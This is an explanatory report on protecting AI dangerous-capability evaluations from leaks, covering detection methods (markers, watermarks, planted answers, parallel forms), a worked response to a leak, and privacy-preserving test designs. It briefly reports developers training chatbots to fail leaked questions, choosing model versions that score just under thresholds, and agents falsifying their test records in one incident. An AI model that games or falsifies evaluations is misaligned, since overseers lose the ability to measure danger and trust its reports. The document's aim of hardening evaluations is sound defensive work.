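The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 cars with such software in the United States, beginning with the 2009 model year, and that some emitted up to 40 times the limit. Regulators confronted the company with the university's findings in May 2014. Daly and Krisher (2015), in *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*, report that the company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators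 refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

This is also a rare case in which researchers have estimated *H*, the harm from wrongly passing a product. In *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health*, Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015) estimated that the excess emissions from 2008 to 2015 would cause 59 early deaths in the United States (95% confidence interval 10 to 150) and social costs of about $450 million. They also estimated that bringing every affected car within the limit by the end of 2016 would avoid another $840 million. CAFEE says the university's award for the road tests was about $69,000.

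The agency responded by adding tests and hiding the details. *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), a letter to carmakers, warned that the agency might test any car under conditions that drivers could reasonably expect in normal use. "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are," the agency's Christopher Grundler said in Good Morning America's *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*. Carmakers therefore knew the subject of the new tests but couldn't tune a car to a specific test.

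The case shows that a company can tune a product to a known test for years without the regulator noticing. To estimate *w*, an evaluator also needs to know how often companies with the same knowledge would do so, which the case doesn't show.

### Help for attackers and for favoured developers

Some exposed material does harm without changing any test result. If the hotel-safe answer key has an 11% chance of getting out each year, and one leak in 20 reaches a thief who would use it, the yearly chance that a thief learns the weak point this way is about 1 in 180. Hotels might accept that chance, but it would be far too high for a missing step in making a pathogen. Only the extra help counts toward *D*, so an answer that is already in a widely read manual adds little.

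A leak may also reach only one developer. Suppose two developers each have a chatbot that would score 64. One hires a former contractor who remembers ten of the questions, trains its chatbot to refuse them, and passes. The other takes the test honestly and delays its release by three months. Some of its customers buy the first developer's chatbot instead, so the test has cleared a dangerous product and increased its sales.

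Large developers are more likely to benefit from a leak, because they more often host their own models and employ people who have worked on tests. If testing is voluntary, honest developers also have less reason to take part again. Giving every developer the leaked questions would restore fairness between them but make the questions useless for measuring danger.

### One fixed set or two new sets a year

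The evaluator can now compare keeping one secret set for three years with replacing it every six months. Assume the following:

- The evaluator tests one chatbot at the end of each half-year, six in all.
- Each set costs $100,000: 100 questions at $800 each for writing and review, and $20,000 to check that the set is as difficult as the others.
- One chatbot in ten is dangerous.
- If the questions are out, the test wrongly clears a dangerous chatbot an extra five times in ten.
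- A wrong release causes $10 million of theft.
- Nobody notices a leak, and a set that the evaluator has not yet put into use can't leak.

With 40 people and five organisations, a new set has a 14% chance of exposure in its first half-year. For the fixed set, the chance that the questions have been exposed by each of the six tests is 14%, 26%, 36%, 45%, 53% and 60%, for an average total of 2.34 compromised tests. With a new set each time, the chance is always 14%, and the average total is 0.84. Each compromised test adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $500,000.

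| Over three years, from assumed inputs | Fixed set | Replaced twice a year |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Compromised tests, on average | 2.34 | 0.84 |
| Expected loss from wrong releases | $1.17 million | $0.42 million |
| **Total** | **$1.27 million** | **$1.02 million** |
| Total at Grimes's lowest rate for people | $0.58 million | $0.75 million |

Replacing the questions is cheaper than keeping them at the assumed rate of 0.5% per person, but more expensive at Grimes's rate. The choice depends just as much on the harm a wrong release would do. At 0.5%, replacement is worth the cost only if that harm exceeds about $6.7 million. For a hotel safe, the harm could be above or below that figure. For a pathogen or an attack on a power grid, it would be so large that the cost of writing questions hardly matters.

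One new set a year would cost less than either design at both rates, about $0.90 million and $0.52 million. It would halve the writing cost of the twice-yearly design and still limit each leak to two tests. These totals leave out what developers can learn by taking the same test repeatedly, which would be a further disadvantage of the fixed set.

Frequent replacement also risks making the test harder by accident. If a new set is five points harder than the old one, a chatbot that would have scored 64 will score 59 and go on sale, even if nothing has leaked. The $20,000 check may not be enough to rule out such a difference.

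Using more sets can also create more hazardous material. If each set contains one dangerous method that the others don't, the fixed set exposes an average of 0.6 methods over three years. Six half-year sets expose an average of 0.84 if everyone deletes and forgets each set when its period ends, and 2.34 if they keep their copies. An evaluator can limit this exposure by replacing the harmless questions often and writing new hazardous ones only when necessary.

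## Detecting exposure and responding to it

The cost estimates for the hotel-safe test assumed that nobody notices a leak. An evaluator that notices one can replace the questions before the next test and correct wrong decisions it has already made. Several ways of detecting a leak work only if the evaluator prepared its files beforehand. Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from ordinary benchmarks rather than dangerous-capability tests.

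### Markers in the test files

A marker, or canary string, is a random sequence of characters that an evaluator puts in test files. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of BIG-bench, a public benchmark with a marker in every task. Developers can search for the marker and exclude files containing it from the training data. If a model without internet access can reproduce a long random marker, it was almost certainly trained on text that contained it.

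A model that reproduces a benchmark's canary string, or marker, may have learned it from text that did not include the questions. The LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both reproduced the BIG-bench marker. But people also put the marker in blog posts about AI testing, and Google removes text that contains benchmark questions rather than text that contains markers. Gemini could therefore have learned the marker from a discussion of the benchmark.

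A marker that appears only in private files gives clearer evidence of a leak than one that also appears in public files. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses the same marker in its public files and its private questions. It concludes that the private questions have leaked if a model reproduces the marker and its developers never had access to the public files, but that is hard to establish when anyone can copy those files. The benchmark's search method is more useful. It checks everything the model writes during a test for exact matches and then for near ones, so an attempt with two of the marker's 28 characters wrong still counts as 93% similar.

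Markers placed in a test miss many leaks. Someone who repeats ten questions from memory won't include the marker, and a developer can delete it and keep the questions. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026), which deals with models trained on DNA sequences, also raises the concern that anyone who can tell markers from ordinary data can filter them out before training. So a model that fails to reproduce the marker may still have trained on the test.

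### Different wording for each recipient

To trace a leak, the evaluator can give every recipient a slightly different copy. Suppose it writes two versions of each hotel-safe question and picks one at random for each of its 40 recipients. If ten questions appear on a website, the chance that a given innocent recipient's copy matches all ten is 1 in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one of the 39 innocent recipients has a matching copy is about 4%. If 20 questions appear, that chance falls to about 1 in 27,000.

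A match between leaked questions and one recipient's copy shows which copy leaked but not who leaked it, because somebody may have stolen the copy from an honest recipient. A leaker can also destroy the evidence by rewriting the questions, and two recipients can obscure it by comparing their copies and mixing the versions.

If the only evidence of a leak is a model trained on the questions, the evaluator could check which recipient's wording the model assigns the highest probability. There appears to be no published trial of this. The closest method is in *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which makes several reworded versions of a text, releases one and keeps the others private. It then checks whether the model predicts the released version better than the private ones, according to *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026). The method detected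 500 paper abstracts in a training corpus of more than three billion tokens (words or pieces of words). However, the 2026 paper found that it could raise false alarms more often than its stated error rate allows.

### The order test

A language model assigns probabilities to text, and one that has trained on a test file may give the questions a higher probability in their original order than in others. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this to detect exposure. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to the file in its original order, then shuffles the questions and measures again. If the questions were in random order to begin with, a model that has not trained on the file is no more likely to assign the highest probability to that order than to any other. Without exposure, the chance that the original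 order scores higher than all of 99 random shuffles is therefore 1 in 100.

Their more sensitive version splits the file into blocks and compares each block's original order with the average of its shuffles. They tried it on a small model deliberately trained on test sets of about 500 to 1,500 questions. The method easily detected sets that appeared ten or more times in the training data and became reliable at about four copies, but it could not reliably detect a set that appeared once.

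The test needs the model's probabilities, but Huang and colleagues point out that closed chatbots often return only text. They also note that a developer can defeat the test by shuffling the questions before training. The evaluator also has to send the whole file to the model, so if another company hosts the model, checking for a leak discloses the questions again.

Even a positive result may be due to chance. Oren and colleagues checked five public models for exposure to eight benchmarks and found one striking result, for Mistral's model on a science benchmark. A result that strong would occur about 1 time in 1,000 if the model had not been exposed. But across about 40 comparisons, the chance of at least one such result is roughly 4% even without exposure, and they did not treat it as proof.

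### Watermarks and planted answers

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the wording of the questions. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each question while slightly favouring half of its vocabulary. A secret key determines which half, and the choice changes from word to word, so readers don't notice. A model trained on the questions picks up some of this preference. The evaluator tests for this by feeding the model the questions and counting how often it predicts a favoured token next.

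In one of their trials, the trained model chose favoured tokens 53% of the time instead of 50%. Over about 47,000 predictions, chance would almost never produce that difference. Over 1,000 predictions, the same difference would be much less convincing, so the method suits large tests better than small ones. On one benchmark, exposure raised a model's score by just over 4 points, and the watermark test gave a result that would have had a 0.1% probability without exposure. On a smaller benchmark, where the score rose by 3 points, that probability was about 6%.

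This watermark also needs the model's next-token predictions. Huang and colleagues avoid that by choosing 250 random pairs of words and editing the questions so that the words in each pair appear together more often. They then ask the model to write 20,000 questions and count how often the pairs appear together. The evaluator never has to show its test to the host. Across four models and three benchmarks, the median result would have had less than a 1% chance of occurring if the model had not been exposed to the questions. When the watermarked questions made up only 0.7% of the training text, the method worked on the larger two models but not on the smaller two. These trials covered only fine-tuning, the training that adapts an existing model. Anyone who thoroughly rewrites the questions can remove the pattern.

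An evaluator can also plant wrong answers. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, add an odd phrase such as "trust your intuition" to some multiple-choice questions and mark a randomly chosen option as correct. A model that trains on the file learns to choose that option whenever it sees the phrase. With eight phrases and ten options, the chance that an unexposed model matches at least seven of the planted answers is

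8 × 0.1<sup>7</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.00000073,

or less than one in a million. All five models that they trained on the file matched at least seven, while the unexposed versions matched one at most.

The method requires just the model's answers, but it works only if the model trains on the planted questions together with their false answers, so it would miss a leak of the questions alone. Few people should know which answers are false, because anyone who knows can remove them before passing on the file. The evaluator must also leave the planted questions out of the score.

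### Records of test runs

Records of a test run can show how a model reached an answer, including whether it found a solution online. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that nobody can rule out this kind of contamination when a benchmark is released, because it depends on what happens in each run. The evaluator therefore has to check every run that could affect a decision.

The evaluator should check the test records for pages or files that contain test material, correct answers with no working, and phrases that match the answer key. A shared mistake is especially strong evidence. If the key wrongly gives the length of a spring as 14 millimetres and the model gives the same figure, the model probably got it from the key. But if the model memorised an answer in training, the records may show only the correct answer. The evaluator should also store the records where the model can't change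 them, since agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of theirs.

### Old questions against new ones

The most widely applicable check is to compare scores on the old questions and on a parallel form. It needs no hidden pattern and no access to the model's probabilities. Suppose a model scores 70% on 300 old questions and 58% on 300 new ones. The standard error, which measures how far the gap would typically stray by chance, is

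√(0.70 × 0.30/300 + 0.58 × 0.42/300) ≈ 0.039,

or 3.9 points. The 12-point gap is about 3.1 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 comparisons. With 100 questions in each set, the standard error rises to 6.7 points and the same gap is only about 1.8 standard errors. Chance would produce one at least that large about once in 13 comparisons, so the result settles little.

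Even the larger comparison doesn't prove exposure, because the new questions may be harder. The evaluator can check by giving both sets to a similar model that finished training before the old questions leaked. If that model scores 60% on the old set and 52% on the new one, difficulty probably explains about 8 points of the 12-point gap, and chance could easily explain the other 4.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a problem of this kind in a fresh copy of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Models scored 11.7 points lower on the copy than on the original. About 3.6 of those points remained unexplained after correcting for a statistical bias in how the copy's makers had matched it to the original.

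Preparing the second set at the start is better. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends setting aside a randomly chosen share of the questions when a benchmark is written. The hotel-safe evaluator could write 200 questions, use a random 100 and lock the rest away. The two sets would then differ in difficulty only by chance, which the standard error already accounts for.

The new questions must also differ from the leaked ones in more than wording. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) deliberately trained four models on leaked questions. The models gained 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 points on reworded versions they had never seen. Comparing scores on the two wordings would show a gap of only 6 points and miss about three-quarters of the gain.

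On a dangerous-capability test, exposure may instead lower the score on the old questions. A hotel-safe chatbot that has learned to fail eight leaked questions might score 59% on the old set and 64% on the new one. The evaluator would need about 750 questions in each set for a 5-point gap to reach two standard errors. An evaluator who knows which eight leaked can check those alone, because a chatbot that normally gets 64% right would fail all eight by chance only about once in 3,500 times.

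### GSM1k, a fresh copy of a mathematics benchmark

GSM8K is a public set of school arithmetic problems that many models may have seen in training. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k. They matched the two sets on number of steps and size of answers, then checked the match with human volunteers. The volunteers solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. When shown five problems, only one of them from GSM1k, they identified it 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

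Some models, particularly those in the Phi and Mistral families, did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The most advanced models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had memorised part of it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts this as evidence of exposure but notes that the study did not rule out every other explanation.

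Later studies have given mixed results. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found drops of 2% to 7% on GSM1k for a newer family of models. *Short-Path Prompting in LLMs* (2025) compared GSM8K with a revised version and found that two large models did about equally well on both when allowed to reason normally, but markedly worse on the revised version when told to answer without showing their working. The usual comparison can therefore fail to reveal that a capable model has trained on the test.

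Differences in how researchers run a test can also create a gap in scores. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated a comparison between GSM8K problems and variants with changed details. The original study reported that Google's Gemma 7B fell from 50% on the GSM8K problems to 25.6% on the variants. In the repeat, it scored 48% on the GSM8K problems and 47.7% on the variants.

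### Exposures that leave no trace in a model

Tests on a model can detect only exposure that has changed how the model behaves.

| What happened | How the evaluator might find out |
|---|---|
| The whole file entered the training data | A marker, watermark, planted answers, the order test or a parallel form |
| A developer rewrote the questions and trained on them | A parallel form with different questions |
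| A model found an answer during the test | The records of the run |
| A recipient posted questions online | A search for the text, then a comparison with each recipient's copy |
| A person read the threshold and told no one | Only a record of who opened the file, if there is one |
| An attacker read a hazardous answer | Possibly the same record, but nothing in any model's score |

A developer that learns the threshold can also pick a model version that scores just below it, without training on any test material. No marker or watermark would detect this, and the model would score about the same on a parallel form of the test.

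### A leak from the hotel-safe test, step by step

Suppose that on 1 September a locksmith tells the evaluator she has seen one of its questions on a trade forum. The evaluator finds a post from 10 May with 20 of the 100 questions and the reference answers to four, one of which gives the lock's weak point. The post doesn't say where the material came from. Other users have since suggested answers to the other 16 questions and argued about the weak point.

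Evaluators should stop using the affected part of a test. In this case, the evaluator doesn't yet know whether the other 80 questions are safe, so it suspends the whole set and postpones a test planned for the following week. ETS similarly suspended its computerised exam after Kaplan's demonstration. The evaluator also saves the forum thread and its own access records before anyone can delete them.

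**The evaluator works out what leaked and who could have it.** The wording of the leaked questions matches the copy sent to one reviewer, who received only those 20. Somebody had broken into her email account in May, so the evaluator doesn't accuse her. It finds no trace of the other 80 questions or the details of the scoring rule. It treats the 20 questions and four answers as public since 10 May, available to developers and thieves and included in the training data of any model trained on the forum. It treats the rest as probably still secret.

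The weak point puts hotels at risk whatever happens to the test, so the evaluator privately tells the safe's manufacturer and the hotels' security managers about it the same day, without waiting for the remaining steps.

**Recheck past decisions.** The evaluator has tested three chatbots this year, with a threshold of 60. It separates their answers to the exposed and unexposed questions:

| Chatbot | Tested | Right on 80 unexposed questions | Right on 20 exposed questions | Score | Decision |
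|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | April | 41 (51%) | 11 (55%) | 52 | Released |
| B | June | 52 (65%) | 6 (30%) | 58 | Released |
| C | August | 46 (58%) | 17 (85%) | 63 | Delayed |

Chatbot A took the test before the leak and did about equally well on both groups of questions, so the exposed questions are probably not unusually hard or easy. B did much worse on the exposed questions and C did much better, and both gaps are about 3 standard errors. B may have been more capable than its score suggested, and C may have been less capable. The evaluator keeps A's result and asks B's developer to block requests about room safes for now. It continues to delay C's release, because waiting a few more weeks would do less harm than releasing a dangerous chatbot.

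**Retesting with a parallel form.** The evaluator uses the 100 questions it locked away at the start, which the reviewer never saw. A scores 51, close to its earlier 52, which suggests the two sets are about equally hard. B scores 66 and C scores 56. The evaluator decides that B must keep refusing requests about safes and that C can go on sale. It still can't say that B's developer cheated, because the company may have found the forum thread and used it as an ordinary example of requests to refuse. The evaluator commissions another reserve set, since it has now used this one.

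The evaluator tells each developer how its result changed, but not which questions leaked. It also notifies the hotel chains and insurers who used the published scores, and corrects its public report. In the correction, the evaluator gives the old and new scores and explains that some questions may have become known before two of the tests, without mentioning the forum.

If leaked questions are harmless, an evaluator can publish them so that other people can check them for mistakes and every developer can keep them out of its training data. An evaluator can also set the conditions for release in advance. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k when three open models with different origins reached 95%, or in June 2025, whichever came first. They also held back a few spare problems in case the others leaked.

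Publicly confirming a leak of hazardous material can do more harm than the leak itself. Suppose the forum thread contains 12 suggestions for the weak point. A thief who tries them in random order will need six or seven attempts on average to find the right one. If the evaluator confirms that the post came from its answer key, the thief needs only one attempt. Confirmation would also draw attention to a thread that few people had read, much as the government's lawsuit drew attention to *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb.

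Publishing only the 19 harmless questions would cause a similar problem, because anyone with the original post could see which one was missing. The evaluator therefore publishes none of the 20. It asks the forum to remove the whole thread under the forum's normal rules against helping thieves, without saying which answer is correct. If the manufacturer later fixes the lock in every hotel, the evaluator can reconsider. If the leaked answer instead described how to make a pathogen, there would be no such fix to wait for, and the evaluator should keep refusing to confirm it.

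## Running a test while both sides keep their secrets

The hotel-safe evaluator's new reserve questions will stay secret only until it tests a chatbot on the developer's computers. The alternative is to run the chatbot on the evaluator's computers, but few developers will hand over a model that cost them a fortune to train. Several designs try to protect both the questions and the model, but each still requires one party to trust another.

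### What each side needs from the other

Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator needs to learn from the owner. If *P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅, the two sides are in conflict because the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide. If *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅, the owner needs something the evaluator wants to hide. The problem is mutual if both are true.

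In the hotel-safe test, the evaluator needs a version of the chatbot without safeguards, because a chatbot that refuses every question about locks will score 0 whatever it knows. The developer doesn't want that version to leak. It doesn't really need to read the questions, but it wants to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and keeping the model secure. The easiest way to check is to watch what the evaluator sends, which reveals the questions.

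*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* distinguishes three levels of access to a model. More access improves the test but puts more of the developer's secrets at risk.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send questions and read the responses | Little more than it risks with any customer |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word, and train the model further on its own examples | Details of the design that an expert could infer from that data |
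| White-box | See all the internal calculations | Its most valuable secrets, possibly including the weights |

With black-box access, safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and limits on the number of requests can leave the evaluator with too few results. If the model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, an evaluator that asks 100 times will typically misestimate that rate by 4 or 5 percentage points. With grey-box access, the evaluator can often read the probability directly from a single attempt.

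In practice, the developer's secrets usually get more protection than the evaluator's. Bucknall and colleagues note that testing is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the evaluator's terms can refuse to take part. They also warn that a badly written law could reverse the imbalance and put models at risk. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) reported that the relationship was still unequal.

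Hiding the test from the developer can also limit what the evaluator finds. After an early outside test of one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the evaluator, now called METR, find more if it had known more about METR's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of the same benefit from deeper access to the model. They might waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but their results would be more independent.

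### Hashmarks: publishing scrambled answers

An evaluator can let developers grade their own models without giving them the answer key. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes doing this with a hash function, which websites also use to store passwords. A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a slightly different text gives a completely different one, and there is no practical way to recover the text from the code.

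Each expert writes questions and answers, then hashes each answer together with its question to produce a code. The experts send the questions and codes to an auditor, who forwards the questions to the other experts. They answer the ones they can and return their own codes. The auditor can check that the experts agree by comparing codes, without reading the answers, and keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their codes match. The auditor then publishes the remaining questions with their codes. A developer asks its model the questions, hashes the responses in the same way and counts how many match the published codes.

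The weakness is that anyone can hash guesses until one matches. Suppose the answer is one of a million plausible chemical names, and each hash takes one second. One processor core can try them all in under 12 days, and a thousand cores in about 17 minutes. Bricman therefore suggests a slower hash that takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary computer. The same search would then take nearly two years on one core, but still only about 17 hours on a thousand. An honest developer would need only 100 minutes to check 100 responses.

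Hashing the question with the answer also helps, because an attacker has to start again for every question. But an attacker with a language model doesn't have to try a million answers. If the right answer is among the model's 1,000 best guesses, a single core will find it within 17 hours, even with the slow hash. Bricman argues correctly that such a model already had some of the knowledge, but having a list of 1,000 possible methods is much less dangerous than knowing which one works.

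In the forum leak, a thief with 12 suggestions for the lock's weak point could check them all against a published hashmark in 12 minutes. The evaluator refused to confirm the answer, but anyone could use the hashmark to confirm it.

Hashmarks therefore suit questions whose answers are both obscure and exact, such as a part number or the standard name of an unusual chemical. They don't suit yes/no questions, because anyone can find the answer in at most two guesses. They are also useless for laboratory protocols, because two correct protocols will almost never match word for word.

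The questions themselves are public, so they may draw attention to dangerous subjects, and a developer can train its model to fail them. Bricman suggests adding less sensitive questions to distract attackers, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions are dangerous, a model could score 90% and get every dangerous one wrong, or score 10% and get them all right. A developer can also lie about its score. The design is still a proposal, and Bricman reports no trial with hazardous questions.

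### Trusted parties that see both secrets

The two sides can instead give their secrets to somebody they both trust. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary, though they expect developers to resist giving up control. NIST's blind testing programme already does this for ordinary subjects. According to MeriTalk, organisations can submit datasets to learn how leading models perform on them, or a model to learn how it performs on other people's datasets. NIST sees the hidden data and runs the tests, so participants depend on its security and fairness.

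A government may be the only possible evaluator for nuclear weapons knowledge, because private companies can't lawfully hold most of it. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the US nuclear stockpile, whose staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information from Claude models in a secure environment. Anthropic doesn't describe the environment, so outsiders can't tell who could see the prompts or how secure the models were.

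The two organisations then built a classifier to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. They had to test it without exchanging secrets, because the NNSA couldn't show Anthropic classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, which used it to build the classifier. Anthropic also expanded some of the NNSA's example prompts into hundreds of invented ones, both harmful and harmless, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the process.

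The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right about 96.2% of all prompts. The 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed were therefore 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. Harmful conversations are rare in real use, so false alarms matter much more there than they did in the test.

Suppose a test had 300 prompts, 81 of them harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless prompts would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 81. Even a 1% false-alarm rate could be a problem. Among 100,000 harmless conversations and ten harmful ones, the classifier would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations and nine harmful ones. After Anthropic began using the classifier, it found false alarms when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second system that reviews several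 flagged conversations together recognised these as harmless.

The classifier and the invented prompts used to test it both came from material that the NNSA chose to share. If the NNSA left out a warning sign because it was too secret, the classifier may miss that sign and the test may not show the gap. The reported accuracy also measures only the classifier, so the public can't learn from it how much Claude could help someone build a weapon.

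An evaluator can use its secret knowledge to label examples that somebody else wrote. The hotel-safe evaluator could ask a developer to invent 200 requests about safes, then mark the ones the developer's filter should block. Each label reveals a little about what worries the evaluator, but the developer never sees the real questions.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave replaces the trusted person with a sealed part of a processor, which keeps its data private by encrypting its memory. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

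1. The enclave starts with published software that both sides have inspected. It creates an encryption key that anyone can use to send it data but only the enclave can use to decrypt that data.
2. The processor signs a statement that identifies the software and the key.
3. Each side checks the signature, encrypts its secrets with the key and sends them in. The developer sends the model, and the evaluator sends the questions and the marking program.
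4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score.
5. The processor signs another statement, which links the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the marking program. The statement goes into a public log.

The second statement also helps catch a developer that submits one version of its chatbot for testing and sells another. If the version on sale also runs in an enclave, customers can check that its hash matches the one in the log.

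The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in an enclave on ordinary processors. They compared this with running it on the same type of processor without an enclave, and on a graphics processor, the usual hardware for AI.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
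| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the extra cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but this is the ratio of $2.61 to $0.12 and excludes the enclave. With the enclave, the cost was about 48 times as high. That is affordable for a short test. If the hotel-safe chatbot gave 100 answers of 500 tokens each, the enclave would need about seven and a half hours and cost $2.90. An agent that produced 10 million tokens would need about nine weeks in the enclave, compared with 14 hours on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

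The lower accuracy could matter more than the cost. Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to compressing the model to fit the available memory and to a difference in how much text it could process at once. If the same changes lowered a chatbot's score by seven points, from 64 to 57, the chatbot would go on sale. An evaluator should therefore test the full model, or measure the effect of compression and allow for it.

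Both sides also have to trust the company that makes the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues cite three kinds of attack on enclaves: studying patterns in the encrypted memory, interrupting the processor at chosen moments, and giving it false information about where data is stored. The signed statement identifies the software, so users can reject a version with a known flaw, but that doesn't help if someone has already copied the questions.

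Running the test on enclaves from several makers protects the result but puts the secrets at greater risk. Suppose three makers' enclaves each have an independent 2% chance of a serious flaw. An attacker could fake every result if all three were flawed, and the chance of that is 8 in a million. But the questions or the model could leak if even one were flawed, and the chance of that is about 6%.

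Releasing only a single score from the enclave stops an evaluator from using the marking program to copy out the model's weights, but it also stops the evaluator from reading the responses to see whether the model refused, cheated or misunderstood. A test that gives the model a web browser is also hard to keep inside the enclave, because every search leaves it.

### From public stand-ins to a real model

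OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two trials of enclaves. OpenMined is a non-profit that makes PySyft, software for working with data that the owner won't hand over. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes PySyft's basic procedure: a researcher proposes questions, the model's owner approves them, and the researcher receives only the answers. This protects the model but shows the owner the questions.

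In 2024 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried to run a test that protected both the model and the test data. They used an old public model, GPT-2, and part of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked a real secret. OpenMined says the trial showed which security and other features the software still lacked.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test that went further. In August 2026, Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models, into enclaves on graphics processors. The Singapore AI Safety Institute tested the model with its own unpublished prompts. AVERI, an American research institute, used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. According to OpenMined, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

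The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on them to keep Google from seeing the questions. An independent host would have less reason to look at the questions, but the developer would then have to send its model to another company. The pilot shows that two organisations can run such a test on a commercial model. An evaluator would still want to see the method work on a developer's largest model and on long agent tasks before relying on it for a dangerous-capability test.

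### Committing to the criteria in advance

Hiding the criteria from a developer gives it a reason to suspect the evaluator. Suppose the threshold is secret, the chatbot scores 64, and the evaluator then announces that the threshold was 60. The developer may wonder whether the evaluator lowered it from 65 after seeing the score.

The evaluator can settle this with a commitment, a short published code that fixes a document's content without revealing it. Before the test, the evaluator writes "the threshold is 60" in a file, adds a long random string, hashes the file and publishes the resulting code. After the test, it publishes the file, and anyone can hash it and check that the code matches. The evaluator couldn't have changed the number to 65 without changing the code.

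Without the random string, a developer could hash the same sentence with every whole number from 0 to 100 and find the threshold in at most 101 attempts. The evaluator should store the string separately from the file, because a thief who steals both can prove to others that the copy is genuine.

The evaluator should also make a separate commitment for each question and each part of the answer key. It can then reveal the threshold straight away, publish harmless questions when it retires them, and never publish the hazardous ones. A reviewer with permission to read the hazardous questions can still check that they match the published codes.

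A commitment proves only that the document existed by a certain date and has not changed since. An evaluator could publish one code for a threshold of 55 and another for 65, then reveal whichever suited it. The evaluator should therefore list all its commitments in one place, say what each one covers, and give the date when it will reveal those it can.

A commitment also doesn't show that the questions were good. If Epoch AI had committed to its FrontierMath problems before testing any models, it would have locked in the faulty answers too. An evaluator that finds such a mistake should correct it openly and publish the score under both answer keys, because a silent correction would look like cheating.

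A commitment also doesn't show that the evaluator used the questions it committed to. An enclave can provide that evidence, because its signed statement includes a hash of the questions that ran. If that hash matches the one the evaluator committed to before the test, the questions were the same. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype is close to a working example of this, since it publishes hashes of the model, the marking program and the questions.

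### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. Suppose a locksmith says she knows the combination to a safe but won't reveal it. You push a note through a slot in the safe's door, and she opens the safe behind a screen and brings you the note. You now have good evidence that she can open the safe, but you haven't learned the combination.

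A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to prove its score. It would commit to the model's weights, run the model on the questions, and publish a proof that a model with those weights gave answers that earn, say, 58 points. Others could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a hardware maker. Bricman suggests that such proofs could one day stop developers from lying about their hashmark scores. An evaluator could also, in principle, commit to a secret threshold and prove that a score was above it without revealing the threshold.

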